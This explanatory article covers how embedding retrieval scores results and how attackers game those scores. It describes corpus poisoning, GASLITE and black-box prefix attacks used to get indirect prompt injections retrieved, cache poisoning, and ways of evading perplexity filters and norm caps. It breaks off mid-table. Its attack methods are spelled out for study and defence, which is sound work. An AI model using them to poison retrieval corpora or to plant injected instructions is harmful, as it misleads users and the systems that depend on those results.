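# How similarity scores in embedding retrieval can be gamed, and why fixed thresholds fail

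## How embedding retrieval scores and selects results

Embedding retrieval searches a collection by meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network, the embedding model, turns each stored text or image into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and does the same for the query. The search system treats these lists as points in a space of many dimensions and returns the stored items whose points are closest to the query's. Web search, question answering, recommendation and content moderation all use this method. The system uses closeness to estimate relevance, but irrelevant items can be close to the query and relevant ones far from it, sometimes by accident and sometimes because someone deliberately made them so.

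Older search engines match keywords. BM25, the standard formula, scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. This can miss relevant passages, as in an example from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) where someone asks who the bad guy is in The Lord of the Rings and the passage with the answer contains the phrase "the villain Sauron". A keyword search has trouble connecting "bad guy" with "villain", while a good embedding model places them near each other. On a set of real Google queries, the paper's system put a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of the questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

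That system does most of its work before a question arrives. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and one network turned every passage into a vector of 768 numbers. This took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index, the structure that makes the vectors searchable, took another 8.5 hours. A second network embeds each question when it arrives. The system could then handle 995 questions a second and return 100 passages for each. Because the passage vectors are computed before the question is known, the score has to come from simple arithmetic on the question and passage vectors. A network that processes the question and passage together can judge the match more precisely, but running one over 21 million passages for every question would take too much computation.

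*The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's widely used open-source indexing software. It can compare the query with every stored vector, which gives exact results, or search only a promising part of the collection, which is faster but misses some neighbours. Either way, it returns identifiers, and the database then fetches the matching records (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*). Each record holds a vector and a text, but the search compares only the vectors. Douze and colleagues describe an "embedding contract" in which the model is responsible for making distances fit the task and the index for finding the nearest vectors accurately. An index can therefore work correctly and still rank an irrelevant passage first, if the model placed that passage's vector nearest to the query.

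The retrieved records may appear directly on a user's screen. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), they go into the input of a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues to fetch the best few passages for each question, then joined each passage to the question and gave both to the generator. They also showed that replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without retraining. This is much of the method's appeal, but it also means that anyone who can change the corpus, the whole collection of stored items, can change the answers.

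Lewis and colleagues also used the similarity score to weight the retrieved passages. Each passage influenced the output in proportion to the exponential of its score, so a passage that scored 2 points higher than another carried about 7.4 times its weight. Karpukhin and colleagues had another network reread the retrieved passages alongside the question and choose among them, but Lewis and colleagues found that they could match the best systems of the time without that step. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), retrieval by dot product with an approximate index is still typical.

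### The three measures of closeness

Take two vectors a and b with d components each. The norm of a vector is its length:

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²)

The dot product multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the results. It also equals the two norms multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d = ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos θ

Cosine similarity divides the norms out again and keeps only the angle. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction:

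cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two end points, ‖a − b‖. A small distance means a close match, whereas a large dot product or cosine means a close match.

A short calculation connects all three. The squared distance is the dot product of a − b with itself, and multiplying out gives

‖a − b‖² = a·a − 2 a·b + b·b = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each and the dot product equals the cosine, so

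‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Distance always falls as the cosine rises, so both measures rank stored items in the same order, and a cutoff on one is equivalent to a cutoff on the other. For example, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.4, or a distance of about 0.63, so a system that accepts items with a cosine above 0.8 accepts the same items as one that requires a distance below about 0.63.

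Many systems rescale every vector to length 1 for this reason. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) describes a tool that helps journal editors spot machine-written peer reviews. The tool normalises the embeddings of 7,772 reviews, stores them in a Faiss index that computes dot products, and treats the results as cosine similarities.

Without that step the measures can disagree completely. Suppose the query is the vector (1, 0) and the corpus holds three passages:

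| Passage vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.0 | 0.71 | 3.61 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Ranking by dot product tends to put long vectors first, ranking by cosine similarity puts first the vector whose direction is closest to the query's, and ranking by Euclidean distance puts first the vector whose endpoint is nearest the query's.

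The index software does not determine which of these measures a system uses, because one kind of search can be converted into another. Douze and colleagues list the conversions. For example, a system can run a dot-product search on an index that supports only Euclidean distance by appending a component to each stored vector, chosen so that all of them have the same norm α, and a zero to the query. The squared distance between query q and stored vector x then becomes ‖q‖² + α² − 2 q·x. Only the last term varies from item to item, so the nearest vector is the one with the largest dot product.

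The embedding model usually determines the similarity measure. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine models in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, including E5 and MiniLM, which use cosine similarity, and Contriever and ANCE, which use the dot product. Normalising all embeddings may make retrieval worse. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained their retriever with each measure, the dot product and Euclidean distance performed about equally well and cosine did worse. That result comes from a single retriever in 2020, and many good models since have used cosine.

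### Top-k and thresholds

Once every candidate has a score, top-k retrieval returns the k best, however low their scores are. Karpukhin and colleagues used values of k between 20 and 100, and the peer-review tool shows five results. This rule returns results even when the index contains nothing relevant. With k set to 20, a search of a Wikipedia index for the name of a neighbour's cat would still return the 20 closest passages.

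A threshold is a score that an item must reach to count as a match. Faiss offers this as range search, which returns every stored vector within a chosen distance of the query and may return none. Douze and colleagues describe its use in content moderation. Reviewers label images and videos that break a platform's rules, the system stores their embeddings, and it then checks each new upload for known violations that are close enough to it. Most uploads presumably match nothing, so always returning five matches would be of little help. Because mistakes are serious, further classifiers or human reviewers check what the search finds.

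A semantic cache also relies on a threshold. It saves a language model's answers, and when a new query's embedding is similar enough to an earlier query's, it returns the saved answer without running the model (*LaCache*, 2026). AWS, Microsoft and other providers have adopted the technique to save time and computation, according to *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026).

Under top-k retrieval, an attacker's planted item has to score higher than the k-th best genuine item for that query. The score to beat depends on the query and the rest of the corpus, and adding genuine items can raise it but never lower it. An attacker who cannot read the corpus does not know this score and can only make the planted item score as high as possible. Under a fixed threshold, the score required is the same for every query, regardless of how many good answers the corpus contains. An attacker who knows the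 threshold and can run the embedding model can test a text against likely queries before planting it. If a system takes the top k and then drops results below a threshold, a planted item has to meet both requirements, but when the corpus has no good answers to a query, only the threshold is an obstacle.

Large indexes compress their vectors, which slightly distorts the distances used to score results. Douze and colleagues note that a compressed index may need a different cutoff to return the same items as an uncompressed one.

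### What it means to game a score

Gaming a similarity score means raising it without making the item more relevant to the query. The way developers train embedding models leaves room for this. Karpukhin and colleagues gave their networks a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it, and a set of passages p⁻ that do not, and minimised

−log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

where sim is the dot product of the two embeddings. The quantity shrinks as the right passage pulls ahead of the wrong ones. In their main setup each question faced 255 wrong passages at a time: 127 that answered other questions in the same batch, and 128 that BM25 had picked for sharing words with one of the questions without containing its answer.

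Training pulls related texts together and pushes away the unrelated texts in the sample. It gives no guarantee about the rest of the 21 million passages, and even less about strings of words that nobody has written yet. Training roughly aims to place related texts close together, but a system that returns the nearest items relies on the converse, that texts close together are related.

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) demonstrates collisions, which are unrelated inputs that a model treats as equivalent, in several tasks, including document retrieval and paraphrase detection. The paper describes them as the inverse of the familiar adversarial example, in which an attacker's imperceptible change to an input greatly changes the model's output.

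Irrelevant items can also be close to a query without any attacker involved. Some models concentrate their embeddings in one region of the space, which is called anisotropy, and some items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Attackers can exploit both anisotropy and hubs.

### Kinds of attacker, and how researchers count their successes

In most of this research, the attacker can only add text to the corpus, which is a mild assumption because Wikipedia and Reddit accept text from almost anyone. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) named the attack corpus poisoning in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. The attacker inserts a few passages so that the system retrieves them for queries they do not answer, including queries the attacker has never seen. Unlike training data poisoning, this attack leaves the embedding model unchanged.

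Li and colleagues assume the attacker can write vectors directly. People share datasets with ready-made embeddings on platforms such as Hugging Face, and others load them into their own databases without checking them. Someone who tampers with such a dataset can put a vector anywhere in the space and attach any text to it. An attacker who can only add text has a harder job, because they must search for words that the embedding model maps to the right place.

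An attacker can add items to a semantic cache just by sending queries. The cache stores the attacker's query with the language model's answer, and another user's query may match that stored item.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the embedding model's weights and can calculate how each change of wording moves the embedding, while a black-box attacker does not have them. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that assuming white-box access is realistic because many services run open models whose weights anyone can download. One small version of MiniLM had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025. Early evidence suggested that black-box attacks rarely work. When Zhong and colleagues tried passages built for one model on a closely related one, the passages succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries, and they failed altogether on models from other families. However, that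 result covers only one method of writing passages, and *From Similarity to Vulnerability* reports that some black-box attacks on caches do transfer between embedding models.

An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish an attacker who knows the exact query, one who knows only its topic and has some sample questions, and one who wants to reach users whatever they ask. They consider the topic case the most realistic, because someone spreading a false story about a politician wants to reach people asking about that politician. Li and colleagues' attacker has no queries and works from the stored vectors or a similar dataset.

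The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one planted item appears in the top k:

attack success rate = (queries with at least one planted item in the top k) / (all test queries)

Ben-Tov and Sharif call the same quantity appeared@k. The test queries should be ones the attacker did not use to prepare the attack, except in scenarios where the attacker knows the exact query. A success means only that the item was retrieved, not that a reader believed it or a language model repeated it. A query with one planted result out of ten also counts the same as a query with ten out of ten, so Li and colleagues report both this rate and the share of result slots that planted items occupy.

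The rate rises with k and with the number of planted items, and papers differ in both, so comparing their results takes some care. Zhong and colleagues count the top 20 results, while Ben-Tov and Sharif usually count the top 10. The number of planted items varies far more. Ben-Tov and Sharif's main experiments plant at most ten passages in a corpus of 8.8 million, while Li and colleagues' standard test plants about 1,000 vectors among 100,000.

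## Writing text whose embedding lands near chosen queries

An attacker who can only submit text wants a passage that enters the top k for many queries, including some that nobody has typed yet. Take everything people might ask about one politician. Ideally the attacker would choose the passage a that maximises

P( a is among the top k results for q )

for a query q picked at random from that range. They cannot calculate this, because it depends on the scores of genuine passages in a corpus they cannot read. It also makes a poor guide for a search. Most small changes of wording leave a passage just as far outside the top k as before, so the attacker would not learn whether a change had helped.

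Ben-Tov and Sharif replace this aim with a simpler one in GASLITE, the attack that their 2025 paper introduces. The attacker collects m sample queries q₁ to q_m and looks for the passage with the highest average dot product. Writing E for the embedding model,

(1/m) Σ E(qᵢ)·E(a) = [ (1/m) Σ E(qᵢ) ] · E(a)

The two sides are equal because a sum of dot products with the same vector is the dot product with the sum. The bracket on the right is the centroid of the query embeddings, and neither side depends on the corpus. Once the attacker has computed the centroid, using 10,000 sample queries takes no more computation than using ten.

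A passage with a higher average similarity to the queries does not always enter the top k for more of them. Suppose entry requires a cosine similarity of 0.7. A passage with 0.9 to half the queries and 0.3 to the other half gets in for half of them, while a passage with 0.6 to every query has the same average but never gets in. In practice, the two measures mostly agree. In *TROPT*, a software toolkit for such attacks, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ranked 14 search methods by the average similarity they reached and by how often their passages entered the top 10 for unseen queries. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

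### Finding the words

The centroid gives the attacker a target vector, but they still need a text that the model maps close to it. Embedding models take tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary that often has about 30,000 entries. Fifty tokens can form roughly 10²²⁴ different sequences, so the attacker can't try them all.

An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to narrow the search. The model's first step is to replace each token with a vector of its own, and everything after that is smooth arithmetic. Calculus therefore gives, for each position i in the passage, a gradient gᵢ: the direction in which the vector at that position should move to raise the score fastest. If e_t is the vector of the present token and e_t′ that of a possible replacement, the swap should change the score by about

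(e_t′ − e_t) · gᵢ

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The attacker therefore takes the most promising swaps, runs each altered passage through the model, keeps the one with the best actual score, and repeats the process. Researchers used this method, called HotFlip, against text classifiers in 2018, and Zhong and colleagues later adapted it to retrieval.

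GASLITE makes three changes to it. First, it replaces tokens at several positions for each gradient calculation. Second, it averages the gradients of slightly altered versions of the passage, which makes the estimates more reliable. Third, it discards any candidate whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back. This check is needed because several token sequences can print as the same string, and the retrieval system may split that string differently, giving the model tokens the attacker never optimised. Leaving out any one of the three changes lowered the attack's success by 5 to 16%.

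The passage must also carry the attacker's message. Ben-Tov and Sharif put a fixed message at the start, where readers are most likely to notice it, and optimise only the text that follows. That text usually reads as nonsense with some recognisable words from the topic.

### Why narrow topics are easier targets

How close can a single passage get to many queries at once? For cosine similarity there is an exact answer. Let q₁ to q_m now stand for the query embeddings themselves, each rescaled to length 1, and let r be the average cosine between two different ones. Call their sum s. Its squared length contains m products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and m(m − 1) products of two different vectors, which average r:

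‖s‖² = m + m(m − 1) r

The normalised mean is u = s/‖s‖. Its average cosine with the queries is

(1/m) Σ qᵢ·u = s·u / m = ‖s‖ / m = √( r + (1 − r)/m )

No other direction gives a higher average, because the average cosine for any vector v of length 1 is s·v/m, and s·v cannot exceed ‖s‖. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the average cosine similarity that any one passage can have with those queries.

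If the embeddings of two queries are 60 degrees apart, r is 0.5 and the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. Geometry gives the same value, because the mean lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, and the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. For 100 queries at right angles to one another, r is zero and the ceiling is √(1/100), or 0.10, which is too low to compete with genuine passages that score 0.6 or 0.7.

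As the number of queries grows, the ceiling settles at √r. So the similarity of the queries to one another matters far more than how many there are. With 100 queries, the ceiling is 0.55 when r is 0.3 and 0.90 when r is 0.8. Since √r is larger than r whenever r lies between 0 and 1, a passage at the mean is closer to a typical query than the queries are to each other. Questions about one politician have a good deal in common, so one passage can sit near most of them. Questions about politics, pet food and plumbing have little in common, and no single passage can be close to them all. (Under the dot product, a longer vector can make up for a poor angle, so this ceiling does not protect systems that use it.)

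An attacker who can plant several passages can get around the ceiling by dividing the queries into groups and writing one passage for each. Splitting the 100 perpendicular queries into ten groups of ten raises the ceiling within each group from 0.10 to 0.32. The ceiling rises further for real queries, because the attacker can group similar ones and so raise r as well. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for large sets. Both Zhong and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif approximate it with k-means, a standard procedure that groups vectors around centroids. This works because vectors of length 1 that are close together have high cosines.

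Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how much less an attack succeeds because it has to use text. They simulated a perfect attack by placing the centroids themselves in the index, as if a passage's embedding had matched each one exactly. GASLITE's passages achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every model compared. An attacker who has the model's weights is therefore limited mainly by how widely the queries are spread, and less by the difficulty of finding suitable words.

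### The first broad attacks

When Zhong and colleagues published their attack in 2023, earlier work had mostly edited passages to change their rank for one query or a few. They wrote new passages instead, using training questions from two collections, Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages from the web. On held-out questions from Natural Questions, the attack success rates for the top 20 were:

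| Model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

DPR is the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues. Apart from Contriever, the models behave roughly as we would expect from the ceiling. With these models, one passage rarely succeeds because the questions cover every subject, and the success rate rises as the questions are split among more passages. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, every model in the table failed on at least half the questions.

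Contriever is an exception. It scores by dot product, and the passages that succeeded against it had unusually long vectors. These passages also worked on collections they weren't designed for. Fifty passages prepared with Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of queries about finance and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. To check whether this happened because the test queries resembled the training ones, Zhong and colleagues gave each test query only the passage that worked best on the most similar training query. Success on the scientific papers dropped to 25.2%, so most of it had come from passages built for quite different questions.

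Contriever later became a common test case for such attacks, but Ben-Tov and Sharif consider it unrepresentative. Results from Contriever alone probably exaggerate the danger to other models.

ColBERT, which represents each text by many vectors instead of one, was harder to attack. Fifty passages succeeded on 11.5% of questions, and much longer ones on 20.1%. Zhong and colleagues also tested BM25, the keyword formula, with passages made for Contriever and passages optimised for BM25 itself, which turned out to be one word repeated. Neither kind succeeded on a single question. That result is for broad sets of questions, but someone who knows the exact query can presumably do well against keyword search by copying its words.

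The passages also failed on other embedding models, so in 2023 the attack looked like a problem for people who ran an open model, and a serious one mainly for Contriever users.

### GASLITE on nine models

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their attack on nine models with the MS MARCO corpus. They compared it with three simpler options: planting the message alone, padding the message with sample queries, and optimising the extra text with the method of Zhong and colleagues.

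The easiest case is a single query that the attacker knows in advance. In this test, the attacker planted one passage for each of 50 queries. GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query on all nine models. The attacker's message alone never reached the top 10. Adding the query to the message put it in the top 10 for 31% of queries on ANCE and up to 96% on Contriever. The older method reached the top 10 for 27% to 100% of queries, depending on the model. On some models it did worse than adding the query, largely because its optimised tokens changed when submitted as ordinary text.

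For the case they consider most realistic, they chose eight concepts, such as Harry Potter, that are common in MS MARCO queries. They used half of the queries about each concept to compute the centroid and the other half for testing. Ten planted passages, about one per million in the corpus, reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine models. On Contriever, one passage was enough to reach the top 10 for all the unseen queries. The top 100 contained a planted passage for nearly every query on every model, which matters for systems that fetch many candidates and then re-sort them. Padding with sample queries, which had worked fairly well against a known query, failed here except on Contriever.

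Attacking queries on all subjects at once is much harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif drew 25,000 sample queries across all subjects and tested on about 7,000 others. A single passage reached the top 10 for almost none of them. A hundred passages reached the top 10 for 5 to 20% of the queries on most models, while the method of Zhong and colleagues stayed below 6%. Simulations with perfect vectors suggest that a thousand passages would do better still, so the success of a broad attack depends mainly on how many passages the attacker can plant.

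Two case studies tested the attack outside this set-up. In the first, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that uses MiniLM for retrieval, and hid ten passages in the first book. They had made the passages earlier from MS MARCO queries, without knowing the test questions. The application cut the books into chunks, often joining a planted passage to part of the story. The passages still reached the top three for 65% of the 20 test questions, compared with 5% for the message alone, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry Potter.

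The second promoted an invented phone brand against real competitors. Ten ordinary advertisements for it never reached the top 10 for unseen questions about buying a phone. With ten optimised ones, the brand appeared in the top 10 for 76.2% of the questions, about as often as the iPhone, whose keywords appear in some 115,000 passages of the same corpus. The amount of genuine material therefore made little difference, though a language model wrote the questions, and real shoppers may ask more varied ones.

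### Attacks without the weights

All of these results assume that the attacker has the embedding model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI keep their weights secret and sell access through an interface that returns the embedding of any text a customer sends. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that such access is enough. The paper studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text and a language model follows them after retrieving it. Many earlier studies had assumed that the text would be retrieved. When Chang and colleagues planted instructions without any optimisation in 11 standard test collections, the text never reached the top five results for a natural query.

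Their remedy is a short prefix, which they find by trial and error. They begin with every token equally likely at every position, draw many random prefixes, and use the embedding model to measure how close each resulting text is to the query. They then make the tokens in the best prefixes more likely and draw again. After a number of rounds, the probabilities concentrate on tokens that work. The procedure treats each position separately, which fits the way many embedding models behave. When the researchers scattered a finished prefix's tokens at random through the rest of the text, it still succeeded for at least 80% of queries on five of the eight models. On OpenAI's model, where word order evidently matters more, success fell to 6%.

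The attacker here knows the query and plants one text for it, so the comparable GASLITE experiment is its single-query test. In that test, a prefix of five to ten tokens gave near-perfect retrieval on seven of the eleven collections. On the harder ones, such as MS MARCO, longer prefixes typically succeeded for more than 80% of queries. Preparing a prefix for one query cost about 21 cents with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's models and at most 76 cents with Alibaba's.

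Chang and colleagues also tested whether better models resist the attack. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, they attacked eight models, ranging from the small, old Contriever to one with 8 billion parameters and including three proprietary ones. The attack succeeded for every query on seven models and for 90% of queries on OpenAI's. The published rates are all multiples of ten, which may mean that the sample was small, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI's model is more resistant. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried GASLITE on newer models built from large language models. It succeeded against all of them when the query was known, and only one, Stella, resisted attacks on whole topics slightly better than average. Models differ in how well they withstand attacks on a topic, but neither being larger nor being proprietary has so far protected a model against an attacker who knows the query.

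*TROPT* extends the black-box attack from one query to a whole topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif took a random search method that others had written for jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its own rules) and used it to write passages whose embeddings land near the centroid of the Harry Potter queries. They needed only the embeddings that OpenAI's interface returns. Ten passages in a corpus of about 8 million reached the top 10 for most unseen queries on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Ten passages made with GASLITE did the same on the open model E5. The demonstration is small and covers a single topic, but it is evidence that a topic attack doesn't require the model's weights.

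The toolkit's comparison of 14 search methods also suggests that published success rates understate what an attacker could do. On four embedding models, the three best methods at corpus poisoning all came from jailbreaking research, and GASLITE was not among them. Ben-Tov and Sharif reused each method's settings from the jailbreaking task, so GASLITE might have ranked higher with its own settings, but stronger attacks still existed before anyone tried them on retrieval.

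#### When the attacker does not know the model

An attacker may not know which model a system uses, and would then have to build a passage on one model and hope that it works on another. Chang and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight models on FiQA. The results are far from the near-total failure that Zhong and colleagues had reported:

| System under attack | Success of prefixes built on the other seven models |
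|---|---|
| Four Qwen models | 60 to 100% |
| GTE | 40 to 60% |
| Voyage | 30 to 60% |
| Contriever | 20 to 40% |
| OpenAI | 0 to 30% |

Prefixes transferred easily between the Qwen models, as expected of related models. But most prefixes built on unrelated models also worked on the Qwen models, so the choice of target model seems to matter at least as much as whether the two models are related. Prefixes built on other models worked least well on OpenAI's model, while prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked well on most of the others.

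Zhong and colleagues tested passages meant for thousands of questions at once, while Chang and colleagues tested texts meant for one, so their results don't show that transfer has risen from under 0.5% to these levels in three years. A prefix for a single financial question probably contains words that any competent model places near the question, whereas a passage for thousands of questions has to rely more on the quirks of one model. None of these studies shows that a passage aimed at a whole topic transfers equally well. For now, an attacker who can guess the model has a large advantage, and buying access to the likely candidates is cheap.

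### The score to beat

Some attacks on MS MARCO failed, while nearly all succeeded elsewhere. The failures tended to be on queries that genuine documents already matched closely. Before planting anything, Chang and colleagues recorded the cosine similarity of each query's fifth-best document, which is the score a planted text has to beat to enter the top five. On MS MARCO this averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. On a medical collection, where the attack never failed, it was around 0.64. Corpus size does not explain the failures, since FEVER, a fact-checking collection with 5.4 million documents, was as easy to attack as the medical collection, which has 36,000.

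Both numbers are therefore scores of genuine documents, and neither measures how close the planted texts came to the queries. A planted text with a similarity of 0.78 would enter the top five if the fifth-best document scored 0.75, but not if that document scored 0.82. The attack works best on questions the corpus covers least, where users also have the fewest genuine results to compare the planted text with.

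Absolute scores are even less informative across models. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query tests, the bare message had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the queries on E5 and never reached the top 10. On MiniLM, the message padded with the query averaged only 0.62 but reached the top 10 for a third of the queries.

### Filtering by perplexity

Since optimised passages tend to read as nonsense, an obvious defence is to look for nonsense. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens it is

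perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the language model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random words score high. A system can calculate this once for each new passage and reject those above a threshold.

The filter works very well against attackers who ignore it. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so the filter would remove no genuine text. It still caught the passages GASLITE produces by default.

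They then tried three changes to the attack. One added perplexity to the objective, so that the search favoured text that was easy to predict as well as close to the centroid. Another considered only tokens to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability at that point in the text, and a third kept the optimised part short, so that it counted for less in the passage's perplexity. On E5, with ten passages for each concept, all three kept most of their success after filtering. Chang and colleagues got around the filter more simply by repeating the malicious text within the passage, which brought its perplexity below that of genuine documents without harming retrieval. A language model can easily predict the second copy of a sentence it has just read, so each repetition lowers the passage's perplexity. A check for repeated text would presumably stop this trick, but not the more fluent passages of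 Ben-Tov and Sharif.

The filter has the same weakness as the similarity score, because perplexity is a proxy for honest writing and an attacker who can calculate it can optimise against it. Genuine lists, tables and badly scanned pages may also have high perplexity, and a threshold high enough to accept them also accepts adversarial text that scores just below it. A lower threshold would restrict the attacker more but reject some genuine passages. The experiments do not show how much less effective the attack would be under a stricter filter.

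Rewording the user's query before the search has a similar problem as a defence. It weakened the attack of Chang and colleagues by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and they recovered the loss by optimising for several phrasings at once. Paraphrases of one question form a very narrow topic, which makes them easier to target together. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack on systems that combine embedding scores with keyword scores, or on those where a second model scores each retrieved text together with the query. Either could be a more serious obstacle, since the planted text would have to do well on two different measures of relevance.

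## What cosine, dot product and Euclidean distance each reward

The vector an attacker should aim for depends on the similarity measure. Take the query (1, 0) and a corpus of three items:

| Item | Norm | Angle to query | Cosine similarity | Dot product | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2.88, 0.84) | 3.00 | 16° | 0.96 | 2.88 | 2.06 |
| B (6, 8) | 10.00 | 53° | 0.60 | 6.00 | 9.43 |
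| C (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 72° | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Cosine similarity ranks A first because only A points in roughly the same direction as the query. The dot product ranks B first because B is long, and Euclidean distance ranks C first because C is short.

To see how much length is worth, keep the angle θ between query and item fixed and change only the item's norm n. For a query of length 1,

cosine similarity = cos θ

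dot product = n cos θ

(Euclidean distance)² = 1 + n² − 2n cos θ

Changing a vector's length n does not change its cosine with the query. The dot product grows without limit as n increases, provided the angle θ is under 90 degrees. The distance reaches its minimum, sin θ, when n equals cos θ. C has length cos θ, so no other vector at its angle is closer to the query.

A is too long to score well on Euclidean distance. An item of length 3 is at least 2 away from any query of length 1, even one in the same direction, while the origin is only 1 away from all such queries. In a corpus of long vectors, a very short one can therefore be the nearest neighbour of every query, whatever the query is about. If the queries lie to one side of the origin, their centroid is an even better position, because it has the smallest average squared distance to them. An attacker who can write vectors directly into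 the database can put an item at either point, whereas the text attacks described so far all targeted cosine similarity or the dot product.

### Length under the dot product

Zhong and colleagues conclude that an attacker targeting a wide set of queries should mainly try to increase the norm (length) of the passage's vector, since no passage can point towards all those queries at once. The query's norm multiplies every passage's score equally, so the dot product ranks passages by their norm times their cosine with the query. Suppose a genuine passage has a norm of 1.69 and a cosine of 0.8. A planted passage with the same norm needs a cosine above 0.8 to outrank it, but one with a norm of 8.51 needs only about 0.16.

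Both norms come from *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025), which repeated the attack of Zhong and colleagues and added a version that needs no sample queries. That version aims each passage at the centroid of a group of genuine passages. On ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments, the attack passages for Contriever had a norm of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for genuine ones. Planting one passage for every 10,000 in the corpus, or a single passage in ArguAna, was enough to reach the top 20 for over 80% of queries.

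Dragon+, a newer retriever that also uses the dot product, was much harder to attack. Its planted passages had a norm of 70.87 and its genuine ones 65.65. Norms affect the ranking only through their ratio, and a passage with an 8% larger norm still needs a cosine of about 0.74 to beat a passage with a cosine of 0.8. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas think this small difference in norms partly explains why Dragon+ is more robust, but they compared norms on only two models and describe the link as an intuition.

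Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that a single passage succeeded on 0.5% of Natural Questions queries against the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO (Contriever-MS). Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas ran the same code five times and got an average of 48.4%. They suspect a misprint in the original. If they are right, fine-tuning protected Contriever much less than the 2023 figures suggested.

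The dot product also has no natural maximum. In one single-query test, Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted a question about the name of the fictional cowboy Hopalong Cassidy's horse. On Contriever-MS, the question had a dot product of 2.36 with itself and 1.97 with the best genuine passage. The planted passage scored 4.29, so by this measure it matched the question better than an exact copy would. Since no cosine exceeds 1, its vector must have been at least 1.8 times as long as the question's. Under cosine similarity, no passage can outscore an exact copy, which scores 1. On E5, the planted passage for the same question scored 0.98 and the best genuine one 0.91.

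Some models that use the dot product give an attacker less scope to raise scores. ANCE finishes with layer normalisation, which gives all its vectors similar lengths, so it probably ranks passages much as a cosine model would. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query tests on ANCE, the bare message scored 698 on average and the optimised passage 719, a difference of 3%. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why other models differ, for instance why their attack finds very long vectors on Contriever but not on a model they call mMPNet.

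Making a passage's vector longer lowers its dot-product score if its cosine with the query is negative. A single long vector can therefore outrank every other passage for every query only if it has a positive cosine with all the queries. This is easy to arrange when a model's embeddings cluster in one region, and much harder when they spread out in all directions.

### Capping the length

A simple defence is to shorten long vectors before they enter the index. Zhong and colleagues chose a maximum norm α and rescaled every passage vector that exceeded it:

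E_clipped(p) = E(p) · min(1, α / ‖E(p)‖)

This leaves the direction unchanged. They tested it on Contriever with Natural Questions and measured how often the top 20 contained a planted passage during an attack, and how often it contained the right passage when there was no attack:

| Maximum norm | Attack success rate | Retrieval accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No maximum | 99.4% | 56.7% |
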